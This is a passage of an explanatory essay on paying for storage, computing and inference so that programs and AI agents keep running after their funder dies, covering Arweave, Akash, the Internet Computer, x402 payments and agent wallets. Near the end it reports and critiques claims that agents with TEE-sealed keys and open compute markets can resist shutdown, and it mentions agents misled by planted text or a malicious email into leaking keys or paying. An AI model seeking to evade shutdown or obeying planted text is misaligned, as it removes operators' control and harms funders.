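If an uploader had put in enough AR at its peak price to cover 200 years of storage, those coins would have bought only four years by August 2026, assuming the dollar cost of storage had not changed. Storage costs would have to fall by 25% a year for that amount to last indefinitely. Coins bought at the June 2018 public sale, at a price of $0.73 according to Blockworks, had gained about 150% by August 2026. Files don't have their own accounts, so the whole network shares these gains and losses.

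Williams and colleagues assume that storage costs will fall at a rate of 0.5%, below the historical rate of 38.5%. They intend this gap to protect the endowment against changes in the coin's price. How much protection it gives depends on how fast storage costs actually fall.

| Yearly fall in storage costs | Yearly bills needed | Largest permanent fall in the coin's price that 200 bills can absorb |
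|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | none |
| 3% | 33 | 83% |
| 16% | 6.3 | 97% |
| 38.5% | 2.6 | 98.7% |

A simulation published by PermaDAO, an Arweave community group, gives more optimistic results. It models many possible futures year by year, varying storage costs and the coin's price, and ends each run when the endowment is empty or has lasted 10,000 years. If the coin's price moves by up to 30% a year and storage costs fall by about 2% a year, the endowment lasts nearly 2,000 years. If costs fall slightly faster, it lasts more than 10,000 years.

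PermaDAO chose the 30% limit because it produces an average yearly change of about 15%, close to that of the American stock market. It also assumed that rises and falls cancel out over time. AR instead lost an average of about 56% a year between its peak and August 2026. The coin's price may also fall just when the endowment has to start paying, because people who expect the network to fail will sell. A company pension fund that holds only the company's shares has the same problem.

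A falling coin price can also bring forward the first payment. If AR loses half its value, rewards are worth half as much in dollars, and miners with the highest costs may leave. Once fewer than 20 copies remain, the endowment has to start paying, and each coin it pays out buys less storage.

Permaweb Journal reported in 2025 that Arweave's endowment had not paid out a single coin in nearly seven years. Williams, Diordiiev and colleagues had expected newly created coins and fees to cover the cost of storage until Arweave held many times as much data as the public web. It holds 371 terabytes, which is far below that level.

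But the supply of new coins is running out even though the network is still small. Arweave started with 55 million AR and reserved another 11 million for miners, designed to be issued in amounts that halve each year. According to Blockworks, 65.65 million were in circulation on 4 June 2026, so about 97% of the miners' coins had been issued and only about 350,000 were left. When those are gone, miners will depend on upload fees and the endowment. The fact that the endowment has never paid out therefore doesn't show that it is large enough.

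longviewoor's *The Endowment Fund* explains that anyone can look up the endowment's balance on a block explorer, a website that displays the contents of a blockchain. The balance is useful when compared with the cost of the data it has to support, which is about $28,000 a year for 20 copies of 371 terabytes at the July 2025 upload price. With AR at $1.82, every 100,000 coins in the endowment would cover a little over six years of storage. Covering the full 200 years would require about 3.1 million AR, or nearly 5% of all the coins in existence.

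### Rules that can change after payment

No single organisation controls the endowment, but its rules can change. The source code shows that the network's target was originally ten copies, then 45, and is now 20. Someone who uploaded a file when the target was 45 has no claim to the other 25 copies. The change to 20 may have made the endowment safer by reducing what it has to pay for, but having already paid for an upload gave people no say in it.

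Arweave has no foundation, and owners of the coin don't vote on its rules. Blockworks names a British company, Minimum Spanning Technologies Ltd., as the network's developer. A change takes effect when enough miners install the new software. Williams and colleagues encourage anyone to offer a new version of the network and reward themselves for the work by creating coins. They expect competing versions to include a copy of the old data, because that would attract the network's existing users.

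A software failure can also stop payments for a while. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Arweave network halts block production for over 24 hours* (2026) reported that the network added no blocks for more than a day after 6 February. During such a halt, miners earn nothing and nobody can complete an upload, but the files remain on the miners' disks. A day's halt makes little difference to an archive, but if the software stopped for good, miners would have no financial reason to keep the data.

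Williams, Diordiiev and colleagues think that a better archive will eventually replace the Arweave network and take over its data, just as Arweave now contains an archive of Gopherspace, a collection of linked documents that predates the web. They argue that the old files will by then be so cheap to store that people will keep them for social reasons. That is plausible for a well-known collection, but a funder can't prepay for the transfer, and an obscure program would depend on someone choosing to copy the whole archive.

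### Paying for two years or a hundred

Walrus, a storage network built on the Sui blockchain, sells storage for fixed terms of up to about two years. In July 2025, Permaweb Journal put the price of storing a terabyte for two years at about $257, or $128 a year. At that rate, Arweave's $16,000 would pay for about 125 years, but the Walrus Foundation was covering 80% of the cost. Without the subsidy, the price would be about $642 a year, and $16,000 would last 25 years.

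Walrus splits each file into coded fragments and can reconstruct it even if two-thirds of them are lost. This protects against failed disks, but someone still has to renew the storage every two years. If the funder dies and nobody else renews it, the storage ends with the paid term, even if the funder left enough money to continue. The shorter term makes the promise easier to judge, since nobody needs to forecast disk prices in the next century.

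In 2023, the web-hosting company WordPress.com began selling a more conventional product, a 100-year plan for $38,000. That is $380 a year if the money earns nothing. Invested at 3%, the same sum could cover a yearly bill of about $1,107 forever, so the price leaves plenty of room for costs to rise. Unlike file storage alone, the plan includes a domain name and a hosted website.

The buyer depends on a single company for the whole century. WordPress.com's owner, Automattic, was 18 years old when it made the offer. If Automattic fails, customers have no network of competing miners to fall back on. But while it exists, its staff can repair the software, and an heir can contact them. The nonprofit archive Permanent.org also relies on people. On its home page, *The Comprehensive Digital Preservation Platform*, it invites users to appoint a steward for each archive and a contact who will report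 their death.

### What a stored program can do by itself

If the funder of the river-gauge script puts a copy on Arweave, anyone who can find the file decades later can check that nobody has altered it. But the copy won't post river levels, because miners store the file without running it.

Arweave pays miners to store the file but not to deliver it to readers. Most people reach files through gateways, which the endowment doesn't fund. These servers find the data and send it to an ordinary web browser. A gateway's operator has to pay for traffic and can refuse to show particular files. If every gateway closed, the file would still exist, but a reader would need special software to get it from a miner.

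Storing all the files that make up an AI agent could be expensive. A model with eight billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing it would cost about $256 at the July 2025 price. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would cost about $16,000. Neither price includes the processor needed to run the model. If the agent uses a commercial model such as Claude, the funder can't store a copy.

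The agent's memory also grows while it runs. If it saved one megabyte a day, storing the new files would cost about $5.84 a year. The amount is small, but the agent would need money and a working payment method every time it saved something.

Stored files also can't be edited. A funder who finds a mistake can upload a new version, but the old one stays on the network, and any program set to load it will keep doing so. After the funder dies, the last version will slowly become outdated. A service that runs the stored code could get the program working again, but it charges separately for computing time.

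## Prepaying for computing time

Running a stored program means renting a machine for as long as the program runs. Two networks that take cryptocurrency, Akash and the Internet Computer, let a funder pay for this in advance. On Akash, the program's owner makes a deposit, and the machine's operator takes payment from it. On the Internet Computer, the program has its own balance, which anyone can add to.

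### How an Akash lease uses up its deposit

Akash is a marketplace where data centres and owners of spare machines, known as providers, bid to run other people's programs. The program's owner describes the processors, memory and storage it needs and accepts one of the bids. The resulting lease fixes the price, according to Akash Network's *Core Concepts*. It has no end date and continues until the program's owner or the provider closes it.

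Rent falls due with every new block on Akash's blockchain, about every six seconds. Paying that often would slow the network down, so the software keeps a running account. At each settlement, it counts the blocks since the last settlement, works out how many the deposit can cover in full, and credits the provider with the rent for those blocks, as Akash Network explains. In a sample lease in Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a program runs for 5,000 blocks, or about 8.3 hours. The provider earns $4.25 in credit and the owner gets 75 cents back.

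Akash Network's customers have paid in ACT, a credit worth one dollar of computing, since March 2026. The network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* specifies that ACT never expires, and that owners can't send it to anyone else but can exchange unused credit for Akash's coin, AKT, at the current price. Credit that never expires is unusual, and in principle it allows a deposit meant to last many years.

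However, the dollar value of ACT depends on AKT. *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* (Javed, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants $1,000 of credit when AKT trades at $1.14. The customer hands over about 877 AKT, which the software keeps in a vault and later uses to pay the provider. If AKT has fallen to $0.90 by then, $1,000 of work costs 1,111 AKT, and the software creates the missing 234 coins. The new coins dilute the old ones, so the loss falls on everyone else who holds AKT, not on the customer or the provider.

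If the vault's coins are worth less than 90% of all outstanding credit, the software stops issuing new ACT but continues to pay providers. A program with a full deposit would keep running, but one that needed a top-up during the halt would have to pay directly in AKT, a fallback that the specification describes.

The specification's example assumes that the average customer keeps seven days of credit. A funder who deposits enough for ten years relies on the vault for over 500 times as long. If AKT lost 90% of its value in that time, the original 877 coins would cover only a tenth of what providers were owed. The software could easily create enough coins to cover the rest for one forgotten deposit of $1,000, but it would have difficulty doing so if most of the outstanding credit were that old.

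### Who can add money, and what happens when it runs out

Topping up an Akash deposit requires the owner's signature. Under Akash Network's *Multi-depositor escrow account*, other people can authorise the owner to draw on their wallets up to a limit, but the software accepts a deposit only if the signer owns the account. *Akash Mainnet 14* (Murty, 2025) describes the feature more loosely, as letting any funded account contribute. If the owner dies and nobody else has the key, nobody can add money to the deposit, even if other people offer it.

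Customers who pay by card use Akash's website, Console, which manages a wallet for them. They buy credit in dollars, and Akash Network says Console keeps their programs funded from that balance. This prevents one program from running out of money while the account still has some. Akash Network says that in Akash's early days, a program whose deposit ran out "went dark, often without warning". Customers who use their own wallets still have to fund each program themselves.

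When the deposit reaches zero, the lease closes immediately, and the owner would have to start again with a new deposit and a new provider.

A provider can also leave while there is plenty of money. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists "planned decommissioning" among the standard reasons for closing a lease. Until June 2026, a provider had no way to give notice through the blockchain. It could close the lease at once, possibly destroying the program's data, or wait for the customer to close it. Under Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a customer can now ask for between one hour and 30 days' notice when inviting bids. During that time, the provider must keep the program running and still receives full rent. A provider that never agreed to give notice can still leave at once.

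After the provider leaves, the software pauses the program and doesn't look for another provider. The owner, who may be dead by then, has to reopen the bidding by hand, although the software invites new bids automatically when the owner closes a lease. The rest of the deposit stays where it is until the owner closes the deployment, according to Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide*. A program with nine years of rent in its account could therefore stop for good because a data centre retired one machine.

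Even a living owner may struggle to find a new provider. *Akash Network*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes their attempt to rent an H200 (a high-end Nvidia GPU), two cheaper consumer cards and an AMD model. After a few hours, they were still waiting for a bid.

### What $1,000 buys on Akash

Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* lists these average prices. The last column assumes the program runs around the clock at a constant price.

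| GPU | Price per hour | How long $1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.16 | 260 days |
| RTX 4090 | $0.36 | 116 days |
| RTX 5090 | $0.58 | 72 days |
| A100 (80 GB) | $1.67 | 25 days |
| H100 | $2.73 | 15 days |

An RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to run an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. $1,000 lasts 0.7 years for an agent that runs such a model on its own rented card. A script that reads a river gauge needs no GPU, and the price of running it depends on the bids it receives. At $5 a month, the low end for ordinary small servers, $1,000 would last almost 17 years.

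These prices are not obviously lower than those elsewhere. Akash's average price for an H100 is almost the same as the $2.74 customers in the wider market were paying in October. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that decentralised AI services still need more rigorous cost comparisons with centralised ones. Renting an RTX 5090 on Akash all year would cost about $5,080, nearly three times the yearly cost estimated earlier for owning one.

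A lease keeps its original price, so if prices fall after the funder dies, the deposit lasts no longer unless someone takes out a new lease. At about $1,400 a year, a $10,000 deposit would rent an RTX 3090 for 7.1 years. If GPU rents fell 20% a year and somebody took out a new lease every January, the same deposit would in theory never run out.

The fixed price also gives little protection against rising rents, because the provider can end the lease and rent to someone who will pay more. If rents halve, the provider has good reason to keep the old customer, who is then paying double the market rate.

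The rules of the network may also change during a long lease. Akash originally accepted only AKT, later added stablecoins, and then introduced ACT. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the network voted in November 2026 to move from its own blockchain to Solana, a larger one. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026) reports that the vote passed with a 97% majority and that the move would take 24 months. Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* lists a one-way bridge for AKT as the first step.

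An absent owner could lose access to money if Akash moved to another blockchain. Solana describes one method for such moves in which the old chain halts and holders have to claim their balances on the new one. If Akash used that method, somebody with the dead funder's key would have to make the claim. The move could also affect the value of the coins that back existing credit. Daodu notes that the coins of the last two projects to make a similar change fell by over 80%.

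### The Internet Computer: a program with its own balance

The Internet Computer is a blockchain designed to run whole programs, including their web pages and data. Each program pays for its own processing and storage in cycles, a unit that people buy with the network's coin, ICP. *Cycles & Canister Management*, by DFINITY, the foundation that develops the network, puts the price of a trillion cycles at about one dollar. RareSkills, a company that trains blockchain programmers, puts four trillion at about $5, or $1.25 per trillion. The higher figure is probably closer, because the network ties the price of cycles to the International Monetary Fund's special drawing right, a basket of currencies worth somewhat more than a dollar.

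On the Internet Computer, anyone can add cycles to any program without owning it or asking permission. This would matter in a case from *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), which invited people to plan AI agents that would act for them after death. One participant, from a family that makes offerings to its ancestors, wanted grandchildren to send cryptocurrency at Qingming, the Chinese tomb-sweeping festival, so that the ancestor's agent could spend it on its own computing. Any grandchild could make such a gift on the Internet Computer, but Akash would require the dead person's signature.

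Strangers can also use up the balance, because the program pays the full cost of its visitors' requests. A sudden rise in traffic therefore shortens the time the program can keep running.

A program on the Internet Computer freezes before its balance runs out. According to the network's *Cycles management*, each program must by default hold enough cycles to sit idle for 30 days. Below that level, it rejects any request that would change its data, but people can still read what it holds. Adding cycles unfreezes it. If the balance reaches zero, the network deletes the program and its data. The identifier and settings survive, so an owner with a copy of the code could reinstall the program, but the data would be lost unless somebody had saved it elsewhere.

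The owner can lengthen the frozen period, and the documentation recommends at least 90 days for important programs. A longer period makes the program freeze earlier on the same balance, which leaves more time for somebody to notice. For a program with one gibibyte of data (slightly more than a gigabyte), keeping a full year's reserve would take about four trillion cycles, or $5. With that reserve, a funder's heirs could still read an archive for a year after it stops accepting changes.

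The reserve grows with the amount of data, which can surprise owners. *The cycles is sufficient but frozen in advance*, a post by Haida on the network's forum, reports that a program froze with 0.9 trillion cycles left. Haida's team had set up an automatic top-up at about one trillion, but the program froze before the top-up happened. A reply suggested that the program might be using more memory than before. At the usual storage fee and a 30-day reserve, about 2.7 gibibytes of data would be enough to explain the freeze. The network has no built-in alarm for low balances, so owners have to monitor their balances themselves or pay an outside service to do it.

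### What $1,000 buys on the Internet Computer

The official guide estimates that a simple program with moderate traffic uses 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cycles a month. At $1.25 per trillion, $1,000 buys 800 trillion cycles, enough to run the program for 133 to 667 years. At DFINITY's rounded price of $1 per trillion, it would run for 167 to 833 years.

Given these figures, the program is unlikely to end for lack of money. The Internet Computer opened to the public in 2021, and nobody knows whether it will exist in 2050. It runs each program on several machines with different operators, so a program keeps running if one operator leaves. If the whole network closed, the cycles would be worthless, because owners can't exchange them back into ICP.

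Fees are fixed in cycles, so cheaper hardware helps the buyer only if the network lowers its fees. A cut would immediately make every existing balance last longer, with no need for a new lease, and an increase would make every balance run out sooner. After a tenfold increase, the $1,000 program would still run for at least 13 years.

An AI agent's code could run on the Internet Computer, but it would have to send its questions to a model elsewhere. The network charges extra for contacting outside web servers, and the company that runs the model charges too. The daily agent in the earlier examples costs about $40 a year for inference, web searches and retries. If its code cost another $7.50 a year on the Internet Computer, $1,000 would last about 21 years, instead of 133 for the code alone, and most of the money would have to be in a form that the AI company accepts.

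### Credit that expires and three-year reservations

Ordinary AI companies sell prepaid credit for much shorter periods. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms, credit expired one year after purchase and was nonrefundable. If a balance S pays a yearly bill B and expires after T years, the runway is the shorter of S/B and T. A funder who bought $1,000 of credit for the daily agent would lose about $960 of it on the first anniversary. The rule would hardly affect the hourly agent, which would spend the $1,000 in three and a half months.

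Automatic top-ups avoid the expiry date on prepaid credit by charging a card whenever the balance gets low. But the bank will eventually cancel the card, which is the problem prepayment was supposed to solve.

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell most of their reserved capacity for one or three years, and AWS lets customers pay for the whole term at the start. The reservation mainly covers the processor. Storage and network traffic are still billed every month, so an account can fall into arrears even when its server is paid for. When the term ends, the server keeps running at the ordinary hourly rate. If the customer has died and the bills go unpaid, the account lasts only as long as AWS allows for an overdue bill.

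Sellers have good reason to avoid longer promises, because there is very little information about the price of computing more than a year ahead. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi, a prediction-market company, publishes price curves for computing that extend about a year ahead and suggest fairly constant costs. Akash's developer has also announced a forward market, in which customers could agree now to buy GPU time later (Overclock Labs, *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute*, 2026). The contracts are for actual machine time, so they could protect a buyer from a price rise, but somebody would have to keep buying new ones.

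### Offers of inference without end

Venice, a company that sells access to open-weight AI models, offers something much closer to an endowment. Its coin DIEM gives the holder one dollar of inference credit every day while the coin stays locked. The holder still owns the coin and can unlock and sell it later.

Dividing the coin's price by $365 gives the number of years of credit that a buyer pays for in advance. A holder who used all the credit would recover a price of $365 in one year and a price of $1,000 in 2.7 years.

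The price also gives a rough idea of how long buyers expect the offer to last. Suppose a buyer could earn 5% a year elsewhere and believes that the credit has a fixed chance h of ending each year. The formula for the critical endowment then gives the fair price, with h in place of the rate of price decline, because in both cases each later year counts for less:

365 × 1.05/(0.05 + h)

| Chance each year that the credit ends | Fair price of one dollar a day | Years of credit in that price |
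|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7,665 | 21 |
| 5% | $3,833 | 10.5 |
| 10% | $2,555 | 7 |
| 20% | $1,533 | 4.2 |
| 50% | $697 | 1.9 |

If buyers were sure the credit of a dollar a day would last forever, they would pay over $7,000 for the coin. At a price of around $1,500, they would seem to expect about a one-in-five chance of losing the credit each year. This is only a rough estimate, since some buyers hope to resell the coin at a profit and others may not use the full dollar every day.

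Venice has to supply the inference every day, long after any money it received for the coin. If holders used 10,000 coins in full, Venice would owe them $3.65 million of inference a year at its own prices. Falling costs make this easier to afford. Venice also decides which models to offer and how much of each a dollar buys, so it could keep providing a dollar of inference a day for each coin while reducing what that dollar buys.

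A smart contract can enforce the lock-up and record who owns each coin, but it can't make Venice's servers process requests. If the company failed, the credit would stop and the coin would lose most of its value at the same time. A funder who kept $7,000 in government bonds would still have the bonds after an AI provider closed, and could use them to pay another provider.

Falling prices help the holder because the credit is in dollars. If inference gets 35% cheaper every year, a dollar buys 8.6 times as many tokens after five years. But an agent that does the same work every day has no use for the extra tokens. The hourly agent might need ten coins at first and only two after five years, but only a living person, or an agent with control of the coins, could sell the other eight. The credit also covers only inference, so even an agent with free inference for life stops when nobody pays for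 its server.

### Why an endowment suits storage better

On price alone, computing looks easier to endow than storage. If the price of inference falls 35% a year and the money earns nothing, 2.9 times the first year's bill is enough to pay for it forever. Storage needs 6.3 times the first year's bill under the same assumption about earnings, using the 16% annual decline that Rosenthal estimated for disks. But the calculation assumes that somebody will still be selling the same service, which is less certain for computing than for storage.

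A computer has to do its work again every day. A file survives a week offline, but if the river-gauge script stops for a week, that week's readings never appear. Running spare copies of an agent is also harder than storing spare copies of a file. Three copies cost three times as much to run, and unless they coordinate which one acts, they may send the same email or pay the same bill three times.

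Computing work is harder to check than storage. Arweave pays only miners who prove that they hold data, but Akash pays providers for each block, whether or not the program is doing anything useful. Its guide for providers mentions leases that remain active while the program is unhealthy, and the deposit keeps shrinking during that time.

A trusted execution environment, which Akash has supported since July 2026, would stop a provider from secretly substituting a cheaper model. It would not help an agent that runs its original code correctly but relies on a website that no longer exists. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that a trusted computer can confirm which site a weather report came from, but not that the report is right.

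Computing is also less interchangeable than storage. A miner can move stored data to new hardware without changing it, but a program may need a particular model, a certain type of GPU and outside services that respond in the expected way. A commercial model may no longer be on sale, and even if the funder has stored a copy of an open-weight model, somebody must still offer a machine that runs it. A lease that specifies an RTX 3090, a card from 2020, may attract no bids in 2040.

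Hu and Long's imagined agents deal with an uncertain future by spending no more than their endowment earns, which should make their decline "graceful rather than sudden". At a 3% return, $10,000 earns $300 a year, or 82 cents a day. The hourly agent's server and transaction fees take 38 cents of that, and the remaining 44 cents pays for about one wake-up a day instead of 24. The agent would be far less useful but would keep running, so the idea can work for an agent that is able to do less. But if the endowment fell below about $4,600, its earnings would no longer cover even the server and the fees, and the agent couldn't rent part of a server for a proportionally lower price.

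## Letting the program hold its own money

An agent that has to change providers after its funder dies needs money it can take elsewhere, such as funds in its own wallet rather than a deposit or credit with one company. The agent can then pay sellers its funder never knew about, without anyone approving each payment, and can keep running after the bank cancels the funder's cards.

A program that holds its own money loses some protections. A bank may question a strange payment, a card company can reverse one, and a person can reset a forgotten password. A wallet has none of these safeguards unless somebody builds them in, so the safety of the keys and the program's judgement matter as much as how much money it has.

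*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes fully self-funded agents, which earn cryptocurrency from their services and use it to bid for processor time and energy, without a human's payment method. Agents today typically run on computing and tools that a human operator provides, as Qu and colleagues point out.

### One payment, from decision to receipt

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, has always had a code 402, "Payment Required", for sites that wanted to charge a few cents a page. Such payments never caught on. Allen and colleagues blame the effort of deciding whether each page was worth the money, which an agent can avoid by following a rule. The x402 standard, launched in May 2025, revives the code. Coinbase and the web-services company Cloudflare developed it, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it, according to Visa.

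Suppose the agent that watches a river gauge is buying a rainfall forecast. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* divides such a purchase into 11 steps. The model decides it needs the forecast, and the agent's software requests it as it would any web page. The seller's server replies with code 402 and a list of ways to pay. One option in a sample reply from x402's *Payment Schemes* is priced at 1,000 units of USDC, each worth a millionth of a dollar, for a total of a tenth of a cent. The reply also gives the blockchain to use, the address to pay and a 60-second time limit. If the agent's wallet supports none of the options, the purchase ends.

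Otherwise the wallet signs an authorisation. On Base, one of the two blockchains that carry 97% of x402 payments, the authorisation contains the payer, the payee, the amount, a start and end time, and a number that prevents anyone from using it twice. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is valid for 106 seconds. Signing costs nothing and doesn't yet move any money. The custody company Fireblocks explains that the authorisation covers a single transfer of a specific amount, so the seller can't charge again next month as it could with a card on file.

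The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The server usually forwards this to a facilitator, an outside service that checks the signature, the amount and the payee. If all three are correct, the server prepares the forecast and sends the facilitator a request to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee, but it never holds the buyer's money, as Cloudflare points out. Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, the server sends the forecast with a receipt. The settlement details include the transaction's identifier, the network and the payer's address, according to Coinbase.

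Inference is harder to price in advance because nobody knows how long the answer will be. The buyer can authorise a maximum and let the seller charge for actual use, but must then trust the seller to count that use correctly.

Nobody can reverse a payment after it settles. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions, and every one broke at least one of eight security rules. Most of the resulting attacks cost the seller or the facilitator money, but in one the buyer pays and gets nothing. The companies acknowledged the flaws and adopted fixes. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) also describes payment without service, and ways to steer agents to malicious sellers before payment begins. An agent can bear such losses on small purchases. If one payment in 20 bought nothing, it would spend about 5% more.

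Network fees are a less obvious weakness. Wang and colleagues studied 119 million transactions and counted over $202,000 in fees, or about 0.17 cents per transaction. That is more than the price of the forecast, so selling it this way makes sense only while someone else pays the fee, or if the seller combines many payments into one transfer.

### Who can spend the money and who can lose it

If the funder keeps the only keys and approves every payment, the agent can't buy anything after the funder dies. The funder can give the agent a copy of the keys, but then anyone who gets that copy can spend the money too. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes agents' keys stored in plain text files and in memory, where other programs can read them. One widely used agent framework leaked its keys after a single malicious email.

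A hardware device that signs without revealing its key prevents anyone from copying the key. However, it can't distinguish a request the owner intended from one that somebody planted in text the agent read. The paper's method, which is for the signing of software and documents, requires asking a person whenever the owner hasn't approved the content in advance. A dead funder can't answer, so the agent could sign only what the funder had already approved.

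Companies also hold keys for agents. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes one such company, Turnkey, which keeps each key inside a TEE. The agent can only request a signature, and Turnkey checks the request against a policy before signing. The agent can spend within the policy, but whoever controls the policy can widen it or cut the agent off. If the company closes, the money may be stuck unless somebody has another copy of the keys.

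A spending limit is probably the most useful policy for an unattended agent. With a limit of $20 a day, a thief who took control of the agent would need almost 14 years to empty a $100,000 wallet. But if the agent's costs start at $10 a day and rise by 20% a year, the limit will prevent it from paying its full bill from the fifth year on, and there may be nobody left to raise the limit. Allen and colleagues suggest putting such limits on the blockchain, which would avoid relying on a company to apply them.

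An agent in a TEE can generate its own keys and seal them inside. Hu and Fangting explain that nobody, including the person who started the agent, can then extract the keys or sign in its place. A funder who notices that the agent is overpaying can't take the money back either.

TEEs also have weaknesses. Their designers mainly aim to stop software attacks, according to Allen and colleagues, and an attack called TEE.Fail bypasses the protection with equipment attached to the machine's memory. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let software alone extract secrets. If the machine breaks and no other TEE has the keys, nobody can ever spend the coins. Splitting a key into five shares, any three of which can sign, protects against losing one or two shares, but it also lets any three holders take the money.

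| Who holds the keys | Who can spend | Main ways to lose the money |
|---|---|---|
| The funder | The funder | The funder dies and nobody finds the keys |
| The funder and the agent | Both, and anyone who copies the keys | Theft from the agent's files or memory |
| A wallet company | The agent, within the policy, and whoever controls the policy | The company refuses to sign, closes or suffers a theft |
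| A TEE | The code inside it | A hardware flaw, a broken machine or a bad decision by the agent |

### Stablecoins, volatile coins and coins that earn a return

Sellers who use x402 choose which coins they accept, and Coinbase lists USDC, a dollar stablecoin, as the most common. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a report by the cryptocurrency trading firm Keyrock that puts USDC at 98.6% of agents' payments. A dollar stablecoin suits a program with bills in dollars, but it normally earns nothing while it sits in a wallet.

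A volatile coin might gain value, but when its price is low, the agent has to sell more of it to pay the same bill. People can avoid this risk by exchanging their cryptocurrency for dollars, but an agent without a bank account can't. PYMNTS's *Crypto Traders Cash Out Stablecoins as Bitcoin Hits 4-Month Low* (2026) reports that the total value of stablecoins shrank by about $12 billion in 30 days, largely because traders converted them into dollars.

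The agent can also lend its coins or lock them up for a return. It then holds a claim on a borrower or a smart contract, and may lose everything if the borrower defaults or the contract has a bug. Suppose the coins earn 4% a year but have a 2% chance each year of disappearing. The wallet grows by 1.9% a year on average, but the chance that the money survives 30 years is only 55%. The agent also can't spend locked coins, so it needs some money available to pay its server bills.

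### A wallet of $100,000 in three cases

The three agents priced earlier cost about $183, $3,650 and $29,200 a year. The table assumes that each starts with a wallet of $100,000 and that its costs stay flat. In the second case, the return arrives steadily through the year. In the third, the coin's price falls steadily by a total of 80% over the first year and then stays flat, and the agent sells coins as its bills come in.

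| Agent | No return | 4% return, only the return spent | Coin loses 80% in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 548 years | No end, $3,817 a year to spare | 110 years |
| Hourly | 27 years | No end, $350 a year to spare | 6 years |
| All-day | 3.4 years | 50 days of work a year | 14 months |

Selling coins as the price falls makes the third case worse. To pay its first year's bills of $3,650, the hourly agent has to sell coins that were worth $9,071 at the start. Its remaining coins, originally worth $90,929, now fetch only $18,186, enough for another five years. Even if the coin later recovered completely, the agent would be $5,421 worse off than if it had paid those bills in dollars. If it had kept half the money in a stablecoin and paid its bills from that, its money would have lasted 16 years in total despite the same crash.

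Falling costs could make up for the crash. If the hourly agent's whole bill fell by 35% a year, it would need about $6,800 to cover every year after the first, so $18,186 would be more than enough.

The hourly agent can run indefinitely if it spends only its return, as Hu and Long's imagined agents do, but with little margin. At a 3% return, it could afford only 19 wake-ups a day instead of 24. If its costs rose by 2% a year, the 4% return would no longer cover them in the sixth year. To keep up with 2% inflation, the agent would have to save half its return from the beginning, leaving $2,000 a year, or about 13 wake-ups a day.

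The rule works poorly for the all-day agent. If it also spent the principal, the agent could run continuously for 3.6 years. Running 50 days a year, it would take 26 years to do the same work.

If the rule is only an instruction to the agent, anyone who can mislead the agent can get it to break the rule. A smart contract that releases a fixed sum each month would be more reliable, since the agent couldn't spend the rest even if it were misled.

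### The operator can still switch the agent off

An agent with enough money in its wallet to run for 27 years may still stop tomorrow, because whoever runs the server can switch it off. Allen and colleagues raise this objection to projects that claim a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They argue that these projects confuse two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy means acting on perception and experience instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy means resisting tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, since it only automates payment so that nobody has to approve each transaction.

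They add that automated payment doesn't require a blockchain, because software already uses ordinary financial systems. But they credit blockchains with one advantage, neutrality, meaning that a blockchain processes an agent's payment the same way as a person's.

Researchers who work on TEEs and decentralised computing reply that a wallet is only one part of the system. An agent that keeps its keys in a TEE and buys computing with coins on an open market need not depend on any one operator. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) write that agents can move between machines on such markets, which makes them "highly resilient against centralized shutdowns". Hu and Long go further, claiming that once such an agent is running, "no custodian can stop it".

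This reply works best against a single operator. A TEE makes it hard for the operator to take the coins, and on a market with many sellers, an agent refused by one may be able to rent from another. But an agent that is already off can't rent a new machine. It needs a copy running elsewhere or somebody to restart it, and the new machine needs the agent's keys and memory. An operator can also interfere without shutting the agent down. Allen and colleagues describe rollback attacks, in which the operator returns a TEE to an earlier state, erasing the agent's recent memories, so the agent might pay the same bill twice.

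The two technologies also conflict. Allen and colleagues say that users have to trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware, because TEEs don't reliably resist physical attacks. Large cloud companies can guard it, but they can also close the agent's account. On an open market, the agent may not need an account, but the machine may belong to a stranger with physical access to it.

Hu and Rong's example falls well short of Hu and Long's claim. In May 2025 the original Spore.fun agent had $114,072 in its wallet, but its developers could still shut it down with a kill switch. It also relied on the social network X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend them. Hu and Rong call these "stacked veto points" and conclude that the agents' independence is provisional. Someone estimating an agent's runway can worry less about any one operator if the agent has a TEE and a choice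 of providers, but the wallet's balance still shows only how long the agent can pay.

### How the money fails before the agent spends it

Anyone who knows an agent's address can look up its payments on a public blockchain. Comparing them with the agent's own records often reveals what has gone wrong.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Theft | Money goes to an unknown address, and the agent has no record of paying it |
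| Manipulation of the agent | The agent has a record of the payment, but the payee or amount doesn't fit its task |
| Lost keys | Payments stop, although the balance is healthy and deposits still arrive |
| Issuer's freeze | Transfers of one coin fail, while other coins in the wallet still move |
| Provider stops accepting the coin | The agent tries to buy, gets a list of payment options it can't use and never signs |

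An empty wallet is easier to recognise, because an x402 facilitator returns the error "insufficient_funds".

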